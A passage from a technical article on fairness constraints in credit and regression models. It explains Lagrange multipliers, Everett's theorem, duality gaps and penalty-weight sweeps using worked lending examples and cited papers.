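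A lender with several budgets, perhaps one for race and one for sex, adds a term $\omega_j(B_j-b_j)$ for each. Complementary slackness applies to each budget separately, so a budget that the model doesn't use up has zero weight.

### The weight as the slope of the frontier

In the shrinking family, $V'(0.05)=-0.2$, and the multiplier for that budget is 0.2. This holds generally. Suppose that $\theta^*$ and $\omega$ satisfy the conditions for a budget $b$, with $\theta^*$ minimising $L+\omega B$ over the whole family. Take any other budget $b'$ and any model $\theta$ that meets it. Then

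$$L(\theta)\;\ge\;L(\theta^*)+\omega B(\theta^*)-\omega B(\theta)\;\ge\;V(b)+\omega b-\omega b'.$$

The first inequality holds because $\theta^*$ minimises the penalised objective. The second uses complementary slackness, which makes $\omega B(\theta^*)$ equal to $\omega b$, and the fact that $B(\theta)\le b'$. Since this is true of every model within the budget $b'$,

$$V(b')\ge V(b)-\omega\,(b'-b).$$

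The right-hand side is a straight line through the point $(b,V(b))$ with slope $-\omega$, and $V$ never goes below it. If $V$ is differentiable at $b$, the only line that touches it there without crossing is the tangent, so

$$\omega=-V'(b).$$

Because of this, economists treat a multiplier as a price.

Boyd and colleagues point out that the inequality gives a lower bound on how much the loss rises when the budget is tightened, but an upper bound on how much it falls when the budget is loosened. If the lender tightens the budget from 0.05 to 0.03, the loss must rise by at least $0.2\times 0.02=0.004$, and the actual rise is 0.0048. If the lender loosens the budget to 0.07, the loss can fall by at most 0.004, and the actual fall is 0.0032. Tightening is therefore certain to raise the loss considerably when the multiplier is large, and loosening can't reduce it much when the multiplier is small.

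Where $V$ has a kink, lines with a range of slopes fit beneath it. Write $V'(b^-)$ and $V'(b^+)$ for the slopes just to the left and right of $b$. The possible multipliers are

$$-V'(b^+)\;\le\;\omega\;\le\;-V'(b^-).$$

The frontier for the lender with three credit profiles has a kink at a gap of 0.20, where the best rule is to approve only strong applicants. With randomised decisions, the error falls by 0.7 per unit of gap up to that point and by 0.5 beyond it, so this rule is optimal for any penalty weight from 0.5 to 0.7. At a weight of 0.6, for example, neither of two possible changes reduces the sum of error and penalty. Approving the middling applicants would lower the error by 0.05 but raise the penalty by 0.06. Approving two thirds of the weak applicants would close the gap and lower the penalty by 0.12 but raise the error by 0.14.

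Where the frontier is straight, the same penalty weight corresponds to many budgets. At a weight of 0.7, every rule that approves the strong applicants and up to two thirds of the weak ones has the same penalised total, 0.40. A lender with a budget of 0.10 needs the rule that approves one third of the weak applicants, but software that minimises the penalised objective could return any of these rules, including some that exceed the budget.

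Menon and Williamson warn about such ties and give an extreme case. Suppose that, for every applicant, the probability of belonging to the group equals the probability of the favourable outcome, and that both kinds of error have the same costs. The frontier is then a straight line. At the right weight the loss and the fairness term cancel for every classifier, so they all tie at the minimum of zero. The multiplier still gives the correct minimum, but the lender has to use the budget to choose among the classifiers.

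### From a penalty to a budget: Everett's theorem

Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed how to use multipliers without calculus to divide limited resources among independent activities. In terms of bias and loss, his main theorem is that if $\omega\ge0$ and $\theta_0$ minimises $L+\omega B$ over all of $\Theta$, then $\theta_0$ has the lowest loss of any model whose bias is at most $B(\theta_0)$.

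To prove it, take any model $\theta$ with $B(\theta)\le B(\theta_0)$. Then

$$L(\theta_0)+\omega B(\theta_0)\;\le\;L(\theta)+\omega B(\theta)\;\le\;L(\theta)+\omega B(\theta_0),$$

and subtracting $\omega B(\theta_0)$ from both ends leaves $L(\theta_0)\le L(\theta)$.

The proof doesn't require either measure to be convex, differentiable or even continuous, and $\Theta$ can be any set, such as the four fitted models from the first section, with bias and loss of (0.14, 0.40), (0.09, 0.41), (0.10, 0.44) and (0.03, 0.46). Model 1 has the lowest penalised total for weights below 0.2, model 2 for weights between 0.2 and about 0.83, and model 4 for higher weights. Each of these three has the lowest loss among models with no more bias than it has. Model 3 never has the lowest total because model 2 dominates it.

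If $\omega$ is positive, a minimiser of the penalised objective can't be dominated, because a model that was at least as good on both measures and better on one would have a lower total. If $\omega=0$, a minimiser may be dominated, because the lender is minimising loss alone and several models with different amounts of bias may have the same minimum loss.

Everett calls the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution. He doesn't promise that it will find one for every problem, though he reports that it succeeds surprisingly often. A lender using the method must choose the weight first and only afterwards learns from the theorem which budget problem it has solved, which may not be the one it wanted to solve.

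The guarantee also depends on finding a global minimum. Suppose the penalised objective of a neural network has two local minima, one at a model with bias 0.06 and loss 0.43 and the other at a model with bias 0.05 and loss 0.41. The gradient is zero at both, so each model satisfies the four KKT conditions in their gradient form for a budget equal to its own bias. The second model dominates the first, so if training stops at the first, it produces a model that satisfies the conditions but is not on the frontier.

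The same proof shows that if a model's penalised total is within $\varepsilon$ of the global minimum, its loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $V$ at its own bias. With large neural networks, however, developers rarely know how small $\varepsilon$ is.

Everett's procedure looked for a solution that used up each resource exactly. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, generalized it slightly by requiring this only where the multiplier is nonzero, a condition known as complementary slackness. They also showed that meeting the revised conditions amounts to finding a saddle point of the Lagrangian. For the lender, this means that the chosen model minimizes the Lagrangian at the chosen weight, and the chosen weight maximizes it at the chosen model.

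They added that for many practical problems the required multipliers don't exist. The four fitted models with a budget of 0.05 are an example. Model 4 is the answer because it is the only one within the budget. Its bias is 0.03, less than the budget, so complementary slackness requires a weight of zero. But at that weight model 1 has the best penalised objective, so no weight satisfies all the conditions. A lender who tried large weights would still find model 4, but Everett's theorem would guarantee only that it is the best model for a budget of 0.03. To know that it is also the best for a budget of 0.05, the lender would have to check that no better model has a bias between 0.03 and 0.05.

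### From a budget to a penalty: convexity and Slater's condition

A budget $b$ is guaranteed to have a multiplier if $L$, $B$ and the parameter set are convex and some model has a bias strictly below $b$. The requirement on bias is called Slater's condition. Under these assumptions, any model $\theta_b$ that solves the budget problem also minimises $L+\omega B$ for some weight $\omega\ge0$.

Boyd and colleagues explain this with a picture. Bias is on the horizontal axis, loss is on the vertical axis, and the shaded region contains every point on or above the graph of $V$. Under the convexity assumptions this region is convex, so each point on its boundary has a supporting line, which is a line through the point with the whole region on one side. If the supporting line at $(b,V(b))$ isn't vertical, its slope is $-\omega$. A vertical line has no finite slope, but it could be a supporting line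 there only if no part of the region lay to the left of $b$. Slater's condition rules this out because it guarantees a model with less bias than $b$, which puts part of the region on that side.

Lenders can usually satisfy Slater's condition easily. A model family that contains a constant score meets it for every positive budget. The condition fails for a budget of zero, because no model has negative bias.

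Convexity is harder to guarantee, since the previous section showed that the Wasserstein-1 bias needn't be convex even for scores that are linear in the parameters. However, the picture depends only on the shape of $V$, so if $V$ is convex, every budget larger than the smallest bias in the family has a multiplier, even if $L$ and $B$ aren't convex in the parameters. $V$ is convex if the lender can randomise between scoring models.

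Franks and Miroshnikov present the penalised problem as a reformulation of the budget problem, which is right for a convex frontier. They treat non-convexity mainly as a computational difficulty, alongside the large number of parameters and the jumps in tree-based models. But non-convexity can also break the equivalence between the two problems, because some budgets may then have no corresponding penalty weight, however good the optimiser is.

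Convexity and Slater's condition do not guarantee that any model attains the minimum. TTIC treats the existence of a multiplier as a separate question and gives a problem with a multiplier of 1 but no optimal point. The previous section's logistic regression is similar, because its loss approaches zero without reaching it.

In *FADE*, Mishler and Kennedy (2021) study a nearly ideal case for turning a budget into a penalty. Their predictors are weighted sums of fixed functions, which can include previously trained models. The loss is squared error, and each bias measure is the difference between two groups' average predictions, taken, for example, over all applicants or only those who default. They square each difference and allow several at once, with a weight for each.

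Under the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, every set of weights for this family corresponds to budgets equal to the penalised predictor's own gaps, and every set of budgets corresponds to some set of weights, with an exception at a budget of zero, discussed below. The weights are unique if the gradients of the gaps that reach their budgets are linearly independent. If a lender imposed the same budget twice, for example, only the sum of the two weights would matter, so the individual weights would not be unique.

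### Signed gaps and negative multipliers

Let $D$ be the signed acceptance-rate gap, the approval rate in group 0 minus the rate in group 1. A budget of $b$ then means $-b\le D\le b$, which is two constraints with two multipliers. Call them $\lambda_1$ for the upper limit and $\lambda_2$ for the lower one. The Lagrangian is

$$L+\lambda_1(D-b)+\lambda_2(-D-b)=L+(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)D-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)b .$$

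Both multipliers are non-negative, but their difference can be negative. If the budget is positive, $D$ can't be at both limits at once, so complementary slackness makes at least one multiplier zero. The net multiplier $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ is then positive if the budget stops the lender from favouring group 0, and negative if it stops the lender from favouring group 1. Menon and Williamson therefore don't restrict the sign of their trade-off parameter.

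For the lender with three credit profiles, the net multiplier is 0.7 at any budget between 0 and 0.20. If the lender swapped the labels of the two groups, the multiplier would be $-0.7$ and the decisions would stay the same. A negative weight on $D$ discourages bias in favour of group 1, unlike the negative penalty weight that Cen and colleagues used to reward bias of any kind.

At a budget of zero, both limits apply and only the difference between the multipliers is fixed, so the pairs (0.7, 0) and (1.7, 1) give the same Lagrangian. The weight on $|D|$ corresponds to the sum of the two multipliers, so any weight of 0.7 or more produces parity. Multipliers exist even though Slater's condition fails, because $D$ is linear in the approval probabilities. Boyd and colleagues note that linear constraints need not hold with strict inequality for the converse result to apply.

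### A frontier in closed form

*A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) derives the entire frontier for regression with squared error, and differentiating it gives the multipliers. The family of predictors contains every function of a person's features and group. The best unconstrained predictor, $f^*$, gives each person the average outcome for people with the same features and group. The excess loss of any other predictor $f$ is the average squared distance between its predictions and those of $f^*$. From here on, $V$ denotes this excess loss, which is zero for $f^*$.

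They measure unfairness, $U$, with the Wasserstein-2 distance. Like the Wasserstein-1 distance, it matches people by rank, but it squares the distance each score has to move. $U(f)$ is the average squared distance from each group's distribution of predictions to the common distribution that minimizes this average. It is zero exactly when the groups' distributions are the same.

Among predictors with no unfairness, the one with the lowest loss gives each person the average of the unconstrained predictor's outputs at their rank in each group, weighted by group size. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the unconstrained prediction at the 70th percentile is 0.8 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. A person at the 70th percentile of either group then gets 0.7. According to earlier results that Chzhen and Schreuder build on, the excess loss of this fair predictor is exactly $U^*=U(f^*)$, the unfairness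 of the unconstrained predictor $f^*$.

The cost of partial fairness then follows from the triangle inequality. Treat $\sqrt{U(f)}$ as the distance from a predictor to parity, and the square root of the excess loss as the distance from $f^*$ to that predictor. The direct route from $f^*$ to parity has length $\sqrt{U^*}$. A route that passes through a predictor with unfairness $u$ can't be shorter, so the excess loss of that predictor must be at least $(\sqrt{U^*}-\sqrt u)^2$. Stopping partway along the direct route achieves this bound, which gives

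$$V(u)=\left(\sqrt{U^*}-\sqrt u\right)^2,\qquad 0\le u\le U^* .$$

The predictor that attains it gives each person $\sqrt{u/U^*}$ times the unconstrained prediction plus $1-\sqrt{u/U^*}$ times the parity prediction. The order of people within each group doesn't change. The overall average prediction doesn't change either, so an employer who used the formula to set salaries, with weights that matched the sizes of the groups, wouldn't need a larger payroll.

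Differentiating $V$ gives the multiplier:

$$\omega=-V'(u)=\sqrt{\frac{U^*}{u}}-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{U^*}{(1+\omega)^2}.$$

Chzhen and Schreuder prove the same correspondence for the penalised problem. A penalty weight of $\omega$ leaves a fraction $(1+\omega)^{-2}$ of the original unfairness, so each positive budget up to $U^*$ corresponds to exactly one weight.

The formula assumes that the unconstrained predictions have a continuous distribution in each group and that the predictor can use group membership. US lenders are not allowed to use group membership, so for them the formula gives a lower bound on the performance lost to fairness.

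It also shows that the group-specific shifts in the previous section removed all the bias with the smallest possible performance loss. They lost 0.0025, which equals $U^*=0.05^2$ here, the minimum for any score based on the same features and group membership. The multiplier, like the frontier, depends on the family of scores. At a Wasserstein-1 budget of 0.05, it is 0.025 for these shifts and 0.2 for the shrinking family.

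For a simple case, take two equally large groups whose predictions have distributions of the same shape, with means of $+1$ and $-1$. Chzhen and Schreuder study a linear model of this kind, in which each group has a fixed offset, and show that the unfairness is the variance of the offsets. Here that variance is 1, so $U^*=1$. Moving the group means to $+s$ and $-s$ shifts everyone by $1-s$, which gives an excess loss of $(1-s)^2$ and an unfairness of $s^2$. The penalised objective is

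$$(1-s)^2+\omega s^2,$$

and it is smallest at $s=1/(1+\omega)$. For a budget of $u=0.25$, the means are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, the excess loss is 0.25 and the weight is 1.

To halve the unfairness $U$, the lender sets $s=\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$, for an excess loss of about 0.086. Parity has an excess loss of 1, so halving the unfairness takes about 8.6% of the excess loss at parity. Chzhen and Schreuder emphasise how favourable this is, and it holds for every problem their formula covers. But part of the effect comes from measuring $U$ in squared units. Halving $U$ only reduces the gap between the group means from 2 to about 1.41. Halving the gap itself takes 25% of the excess loss at parity.

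### The effect of squaring the bias measure

In the same example, the Wasserstein-1 bias $d$ is the distance between the two group means, $2s$. The frontier consists of the same models as before, since the cheapest way to bring two group means closer together is to shift everyone in a group by the same amount. But the formulas for the frontier and its multiplier are different:

$$V(d)=\left(1-\frac d2\right)^2,\qquad \omega=1-\frac d2 .$$

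| Group means | Excess loss | Squared measure $u$ | Weight on $u$ | Wasserstein-1 bias $d$ | Weight on $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ±0.71 | 0.086 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| ±0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ±0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ±0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no finite weight | 0 | 1 or more |

A penalty weight of 1 removes all of the Wasserstein-1 bias. With the squared measure, the same weight leaves the group means 1 apart, and no finite weight makes them equal. A reported penalty weight therefore means little without the bias measure it was applied to.

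A small step away from parity shows why. If the lender lets the group means separate slightly, to $+s$ and $-s$, the loss falls by about $2s$. The squared penalty rises by $\omega s^2$, which is less than $2s$ for small enough $s$, however large $\omega$ is, so some disparity always lowers the total. The Wasserstein-1 penalty rises by $2\omega s$, in proportion to the step, so a weight of 1 is enough to offset the fall in loss.

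The stationarity condition gives the same answer. At $s=0$ the loss has derivative $-2$ and $s^2$ has derivative zero, so stationarity would require $-2+\omega\cdot0=0$, which no weight $\omega$ satisfies. The Wasserstein-1 bias, $2|s|$, has a kink at zero with slopes from $-2$ to $2$, so the condition can hold there for any weight of at least 1.

TTIC give the simplest example of this failure, the problem of minimising $x$ subject to $x^2\le0$. The only feasible point, $x=0$, does not satisfy the KKT conditions. If the limit on $x^2$ rises from 0 to $u$, the minimum falls to $-\sqrt u$, which is infinitely steep at $u=0$. Chzhen and Schreuder's frontier also has a square-root term. With $U^*=1$ it is $V(u)=1-2\sqrt u+u$, which is infinitely steep at parity.

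Slater's condition fails at a budget of zero, so a finite multiplier is not guaranteed there, though one may still exist. The unsquared measure has one even though the condition fails for it too. In another of TTIC's examples, minimising $x^2$ subject to $x^2\le0$, every non-negative multiplier works. This corresponds to a lender whose unconstrained model already has parity. For a convex frontier that is continuous at zero, a finite multiplier exists exactly when the frontier's slope there is finite.

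This is the exception in Mishler and Kennedy's result. They state that every budget has a finite weight, and they allow budgets of zero. But their closed-form solution implies that, with a single gap, the penalised predictor's gap equals the original gap divided by $1+\omega\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that depends on the data. No finite weight therefore reduces the gap to zero unless it was already zero. Their proof relies on a property of problems with linear constraints. The budget is linear when written as a limit on the absolute gap, but the weight in their penalised objective multiplies the squared gap. The result holds for every positive budget, and exact parity has a finite multiplier if the penalty is on the absolute gap.

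The squared form has no kink, and in Mishler and Kennedy's family it gives a formula for the best predictor at every weight, so they don't need an iterative search. Franks and Miroshnikov note that averaging squared instead of absolute gaps over all cut-offs gives Cramér's distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. When the scores have smooth distributions, the gradient of Cramér's distance is also zero at parity, so a developer who penalises it should expect some bias to remain at any finite weight, unless the lowest-loss model has none.

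## What varying the penalty weight traces out

Minimising the penalised objective $L+\omega B$ at one weight gives a lender one model. To get several to choose from, developers usually run a sweep, in which they repeat the minimisation at increasing weights, starting from zero, and plot each model's bias and loss. As the weight increases, the results move only towards less bias and more loss, but the sweep can skip parts of the frontier, including models that a lender might prefer.

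### Why the sweep moves in one direction

Suppose that model 1 minimises the penalised objective at a weight $\omega_1$, and model 2 at a higher weight $\omega_2$. At its own weight, each model is at least as good as the other:

$$L_1+\omega_1B_1\le L_2+\omega_1B_2,\qquad L_2+\omega_2B_2\le L_1+\omega_2B_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves

$$(\omega_2-\omega_1)(B_2-B_1)\le 0,$$

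so $B_2\le B_1$. The first inequality then gives $L_1-L_2\le\omega_1(B_2-B_1)\le0$, so $L_1\le L_2$. Raising the weight therefore never raises the bias and never lowers the loss, even if neither measure is convex.

The same two inequalities limit how much loss a step adds:

$$\omega_1(B_1-B_2)\;\le\;L_2-L_1\;\le\;\omega_2(B_1-B_2).$$

If raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the bias by 0.04, the loss must rise by between 0.008 and 0.012.

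Developers can use this to check their training. If a higher weight produces more bias on the training data, at least one of the runs missed the global minimum. The miss may be tiny, because when each run ends within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, raising the weight from $\omega_1$ to $\omega_2$ can still increase the bias by as much as $2\varepsilon/(\omega_2-\omega_1)$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and weights 0.01 apart, the bias can rise by 0.2, so a finely spaced sweep can look erratic even though every run was nearly optimal.

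### Sliding a line up to the attainable set

Each model in the family is a point on a graph with bias $B$ on the horizontal axis and loss $L$ on the vertical axis, and together these points form the attainable set. All points with the same penalised total $c$ lie on the line $L=c-\omega B$, which has slope $-\omega$ and meets the loss axis at $c$. Minimising the total therefore means finding the lowest line with this slope that touches the attainable set. The model at the point of contact is the minimiser, and the line meets the loss axis at the minimum total, $m(\omega)$.

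At a weight of zero, the line is horizontal and touches the set where loss is lowest. As the weight increases, the line gets steeper and the point of contact moves left along the frontier.

The frontier function $V$ never goes below any of these lines, so $V(b)\ge m(\omega)-\omega b$ at every weight. Taking the highest line at each budget gives

$$\widehat V(b)=\max_{\omega\ge0}\,\big[m(\omega)-\omega b\big].$$

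This is the lower convex envelope of $V$, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. For a finite list of models, it looks like a string pulled tight beneath the points. A frontier point is supported if one of the lines touches it. Points above the string are unsupported, because any line sliding upwards reaches another point in the set first.

If $V$ is convex, it equals the envelope, and a complete sweep can reach every efficient point, though exact parity may require an infinite weight. If $V$ isn't convex, the sweep recovers only the points where $V$ meets the envelope.

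### A sweep over six cells of applicants

Suppose a lender divides its applicants into six cells of equal size, three in group A and three in group B. The chances of repayment are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 in group A's cells and 0.8, 0.45 and 0.3 in group B's. The loss is the error rate, and the bias is the gap between the two groups' approval rates.

With no penalty, the lender approves every cell with a repayment chance above 0.5, which includes all of group A and a third of group B. The error rate is the average of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.3, which is 0.2917.

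Approving the 0.45 cell in group B narrows the gap with the smallest increase in error. The error in that cell rises from 0.45 to 0.55, which adds $0.10/6$ to the overall rate. Refusing the 0.6 cell in group A has the next smallest increase, $0.20/6$, and closes the gap completely.

| Decision rule | Gap | Error rate | Penalty weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all of A and the 0.8 cell of B | 2/3 | 0.2917 | below 0.05 |
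| Also approve the 0.45 cell of B | 1/3 | 0.3083 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Also refuse the 0.6 cell of A | 0 | 0.3417 | above 0.10 |

The lender could raise the weight from 0 to 0.04 and nothing would change. At 0.05 the gap drops from 2/3 to 1/3, and at 0.10 it drops to zero. Each of these last two weights is the slope between two neighbouring rules, which is the added error divided by the reduction in the gap.

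Suppose the lender has a budget of 0.2. If it must treat everyone in a cell alike, the gap can only be a multiple of 1/3, so the lender has to go to parity, with an error rate of 0.3417. If it can randomise, it refuses only 40% of the 0.6 cell in group A, which gives a gap of 0.2 and an error rate of 0.3217. At a weight of 0.10, every refusal probability for that cell gives the same penalised total, so the lender must use the budget to choose one.

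The rule with a gap of 1/3 approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 40%, so a lender can apply it without knowing anyone's group. The lottery and the parity rule require group membership, because they refuse some or all of the people in group A who have a 60% chance of repaying while approving people in group B who have a 45% chance. A US lender could not legally apply those two rules.

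### How the penalty moves each applicant's threshold

In the example, varying the penalty weight $\omega$ moves two approval thresholds, one for each group. Each group is half the population, so approving a small share $\Delta$ of all applicants from group A widens the gap by $2\Delta$. If their chance of repayment is $p$, it also changes the error rate by $(1-2p)\Delta$. Approval lowers the penalised total only if $1-2p+2\omega<0$, which means $p>0.5+\omega$. Approving applicants from group B narrows the gap, so their condition is $p>0.5-\omega$. At a weight of 0.08, the lender approves applicants from group A whose chance of repayment is above 0.58 and applicants from group B whose chance is above 0.42. The thresholds stop moving apart once the gap has closed, because going further would open a gap in the other direction.

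Menon and Williamson derive the general rule, which also covers lenders who can't see group membership. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that an applicant with features $x$ repays, $q(x)$ the chance that such an applicant belongs to group A, and $\pi$ group A's share of the population. While group A has the higher approval rate, their result for the error rate and the approval gap amounts to approving an applicant if

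$$p(x)\;>\;\frac12+\omega\,\frac{q(x)-\pi}{2\pi(1-\pi)} .$$

The penalty raises the threshold for people whose features suggest group A and lowers it for people whose features suggest group B, with larger shifts when the evidence is stronger. If the features determine membership, $q(x)$ is 0 or 1 and the rule reduces to one constant threshold per group, as in the six cells. With equal groups and a weight of 0.08, an applicant whose features give a 75% chance of belonging to group A has a threshold of 0.54.

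That applicant may belong to group B. A lender that can't use group membership therefore imposes a higher threshold on some members of the group that the penalty should help, because their application data resembles the other group's.

For equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay, Menon and Williamson find that the correction multiplies the repayment probability instead of adding to the threshold. An applicant who is unlikely to repay contributes little to that gap, so the penalty affects the lender's decision about them less. In both cases the best rule is deterministic except for applicants exactly at their threshold. In the six-cell example, a sixth of the population reaches the threshold at once, so the sweep jumps. If repayment chances varied smoothly among applicants, hardly anyone would be exactly at the threshold for a given weight, and the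 gap would usually shrink gradually.

### Threshold rules along the whole frontier

The threshold result doesn't depend on using a penalty. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that every efficient decision rule applies a threshold to the success probability within each group, provided the rule may treat the groups separately. To measure bias, they average the benefit or harm of decisions to the people in each group and compute one fairness score from the averages. The benefit or harm to a person may depend on whether that person would succeed. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and several non-egalitarian measures are special cases, but equalised odds is not, because it involves two comparisons at once.

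The proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose a rule refuses some people in a group while approving others in the same group who are less likely to succeed. If everyone benefits equally from approval, the lender can swap one set for the other without changing the group's average benefit. The swap earns the lender more and leaves the fairness score unchanged, so the original rule wasn't efficient. Every rule except a threshold rule allows such a swap, so an efficient rule must be a threshold rule.

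When approval can harm people, the efficient rule may approve those below a threshold and refuse those above it. Wilms and Heitz give a synthetic example in which approval is worth 1 to a person who succeeds and −1 to one who fails, like a treatment that saves sick patients and harms healthy ones. The decision-maker gains 1 from each success and loses 0.5 from each failure, so without a fairness requirement it approves everyone whose chance of success is above a third. As the permitted bias falls to about 0.18, the threshold in one group rises to 0.42, while in the other group the threshold falls until everybody is approved. Below 0.18, the decision-maker begins to refuse the people in the second group who are most likely to succeed. This rule is efficient in terms of bias and performance, but few people would call it fair, because it narrows the gap by making the better-off group worse off.

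Wilms and Heitz describe the efficient rules as deterministic, which is true when success probabilities are continuously distributed. When the probabilities take only a few values, as in the six cells, the best randomised rule can require a lottery among people exactly at the threshold, and their proof allows for a fractional decision there.

Wilms and Heitz also examined a published training algorithm that minimises logistic loss and the approval gap together without using the protected attribute as a feature. On census data, where the task is to predict which adults earn more than $50,000, they chose a classifier with an approval gap of 0.05 and plotted its approval rate against estimated success probability for each group. The curves rose at different probabilities, so the classifier had in effect learned group-specific thresholds from the other features. They call this anecdotal, but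 Menon and Williamson's formula predicts it. The formula also predicts that the best rule without group membership would have somewhat blurred thresholds, because two members of the same group with the same success probability can have features that point to different groups.

### An efficient model that no weight selects

The three rules in the six-cell table are all supported. Now take three models whose bias and loss are $(0,\,0.40)$, $(0.10,\,0.36)$ and $(0.20,\,0.30)$. None dominates another, so all three are efficient. Their penalised totals are

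$$0.40,\qquad 0.36+0.10\,\omega,\qquad 0.30+0.20\,\omega .$$

The middle model beats the first only if $\omega<0.4$ and the third only if $\omega>0.6$, so it is not optimal at any weight. As $\omega$ increases, the sweep switches directly from the third model to the first at $\omega=0.5$, where both have a total of 0.40 and the middle model has 0.41.

The reason is that reducing bias from 0.20 to 0.10 adds 0.06 to the loss, while reducing it from 0.10 to zero adds only 0.04. A weight high enough to justify the first reduction is therefore more than high enough to justify the second.

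This can happen when decisions are all-or-nothing and the cells differ in size. Suppose the gap is 0.20 and the lender can reduce it by refusing a small cell (10% of the favoured group) or a large one (20%). Refusing the small cell adds 0.06 to the loss, or 0.6 per unit of gap closed, and refusing the large one adds 0.10, or 0.5 per unit. As the weight rises, the lender therefore refuses the large cell first, which closes the gap and leaves no reason to refuse the small one. But a lender with a gap budget of 0.10 would do better to refuse only the small cell.

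This limitation has been known since at least 1968, when *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* showed that, in yes-or-no allocation problems, multipliers can produce an optimum only if it is an extreme point of the corresponding convex set. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), Chamon, Paternain and colleagues warn that a constrained machine learning problem may have no set of penalty weights that solves it. By Everett's theorem, every model the sweep finds at positive weights is still efficient, so the results don't reveal whether the sweep has missed a model.

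A developer may train the missing model and then discard it. Franks and Miroshnikov record the bias and loss of the models that training passes through at each weight. At the end, their algorithm uses the convex envelope of these points to decide which models to keep, so it would remove the middle model above even if training had passed through it. A developer who wanted to keep that model could instead discard only the dominated models.

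### The duality gap

The duality gap measures how far penalised problems fall short at a given budget. It is the true minimum loss minus the best lower bound that any weight provides:

$$V(b)-\max_{\omega\ge0}\Big[\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\big(L(\theta)+\omega B(\theta)\big)-\omega b\Big].$$

The second term is the envelope $\widehat V(b)$, so on a graph the gap is the vertical distance from $V$ down to the envelope, which can't be negative.

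For the three models and a budget of 0.10, the bound is 0.34 at a weight of 0.4, 0.35 at 0.5 and 0.34 at 0.6. The best bound is therefore 0.35. The true minimum is 0.36, so the duality gap is 0.01.

The gap can be positive even when the sweep hasn't missed a model. In the six-cell example, the gap at a budget of 0.2 is $0.3417-0.3217=0.02$, yet the sweep finds the parity rule, which is the best fixed rule for that budget. The gap is positive because no fixed rule has the bias and loss of the point on the string. For the three models, the gap at a budget of 0.10 is positive and the sweep does miss a model there.

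### Why even steps in the weight give uneven points

A sweep can also miss supported models if its weights are badly spaced. In the six-cell example with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the weight of 0 gives the unconstrained rule and the other five all give the parity rule. The rule with a gap of 1/3 never appears, although every weight between 0.05 and 0.10 would select it.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, trace the problem to the fact that each weight finds the point where the frontier's slope is $-\omega$, so even steps in the weight are even steps in slope. Where the frontier curves sharply, the slope changes a great deal over a short distance and many weights lead to almost the same model, but where it is nearly straight, one small step in the weight can cross most of the range. If $V$ is smooth, a small increase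 $d\omega$ in the weight lowers the bias by $d\omega/V''(b)$.

The closed-form regression frontier in the previous section shows how strong this effect can be. With an initial unfairness of 1, a weight of $\omega$ leaves unfairness of $1/(1+\omega)^2$. Weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give unfairness of 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, so the first step covers three quarters of the range. To get evenly spaced values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the lender would need weights of 0, 0.12, 0.29, 0.58 and 1.24. The family that shrinks scores towards their average is an exception. Its frontier is a parabola, so even steps in the weight give even steps in bias.

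One remedy is to choose each new weight from the results so far, using the slope of the line between two neighbouring models as the next weight. In the six-cell example, the slope between the unconstrained rule and parity is 0.075. At that weight both have a total of 0.3417, and the rule between them has a lower total of 0.3333, so the search finds it. If no model has a lower total than the two ends, the envelope has no further corner between them. For the three models, the search tries a weight of 0.5, finds nothing better than the ends and stops, missing the middle model.

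Normal-boundary intersection, a later method by Das and Dennis, finds points on the frontier without using weights. It joins the two ends of the frontier with a straight line, marks evenly spaced points on the line and searches at right angles from each one until it reaches the boundary. In lecture slides for an MIT course, de Weck and Willcox call the resulting spread remarkably even. They add that when the boundary is concave enough, some of the points are dominated and the user has to filter them out.

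### Randomising between models

A lender can reach any point on the envelope by randomising. If it tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the first and third models, its expected loss is 0.35 and its bias is at most 0.10. This loss is lower than the middle model's 0.36, so the middle model is efficient only if the lender can't randomise.

Randomising treats like cases differently and leaves refused applicants without a proper explanation, as with the three credit profiles earlier. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, share the concern about explanation. They also consider randomising impractical for large models, because methods that rely on it must store a growing collection of trained models and draw from it.

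In the six-cell example, with a budget of 0.2 and no lottery, the lender refuses everyone in group A's 0.6 cell. The lottery does have the advantage of giving each of them a 60% chance of approval and lowering the overall error rate by two percentage points. For credit, however, being unable to give refused applicants a reason seems to matter more than two points of accuracy.

If a lender randomises, its accuracy depends on which decisions it randomises. Some methods start from a trained classifier and flip a random share of one group's decisions. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, prove that moving the thresholds as well gives higher accuracy at the same level of equalised odds, provided that each group's ROC curve, which plots true-positive against false-positive rates, is concave. In the six-cell example, refusing a random third of group A adds 0.078 to the error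 rate, because it turns away many people who are very likely to repay. Refusing the third least likely to repay narrows the approval gap just as much but adds only 0.033.

### Imposing the budget directly

With a finite list of trained models, the lender can discard those that exceed the budget and take the one with the lowest loss among the rest, without using a penalty. With a budget of 0.10, the lender would choose the middle of the three models.

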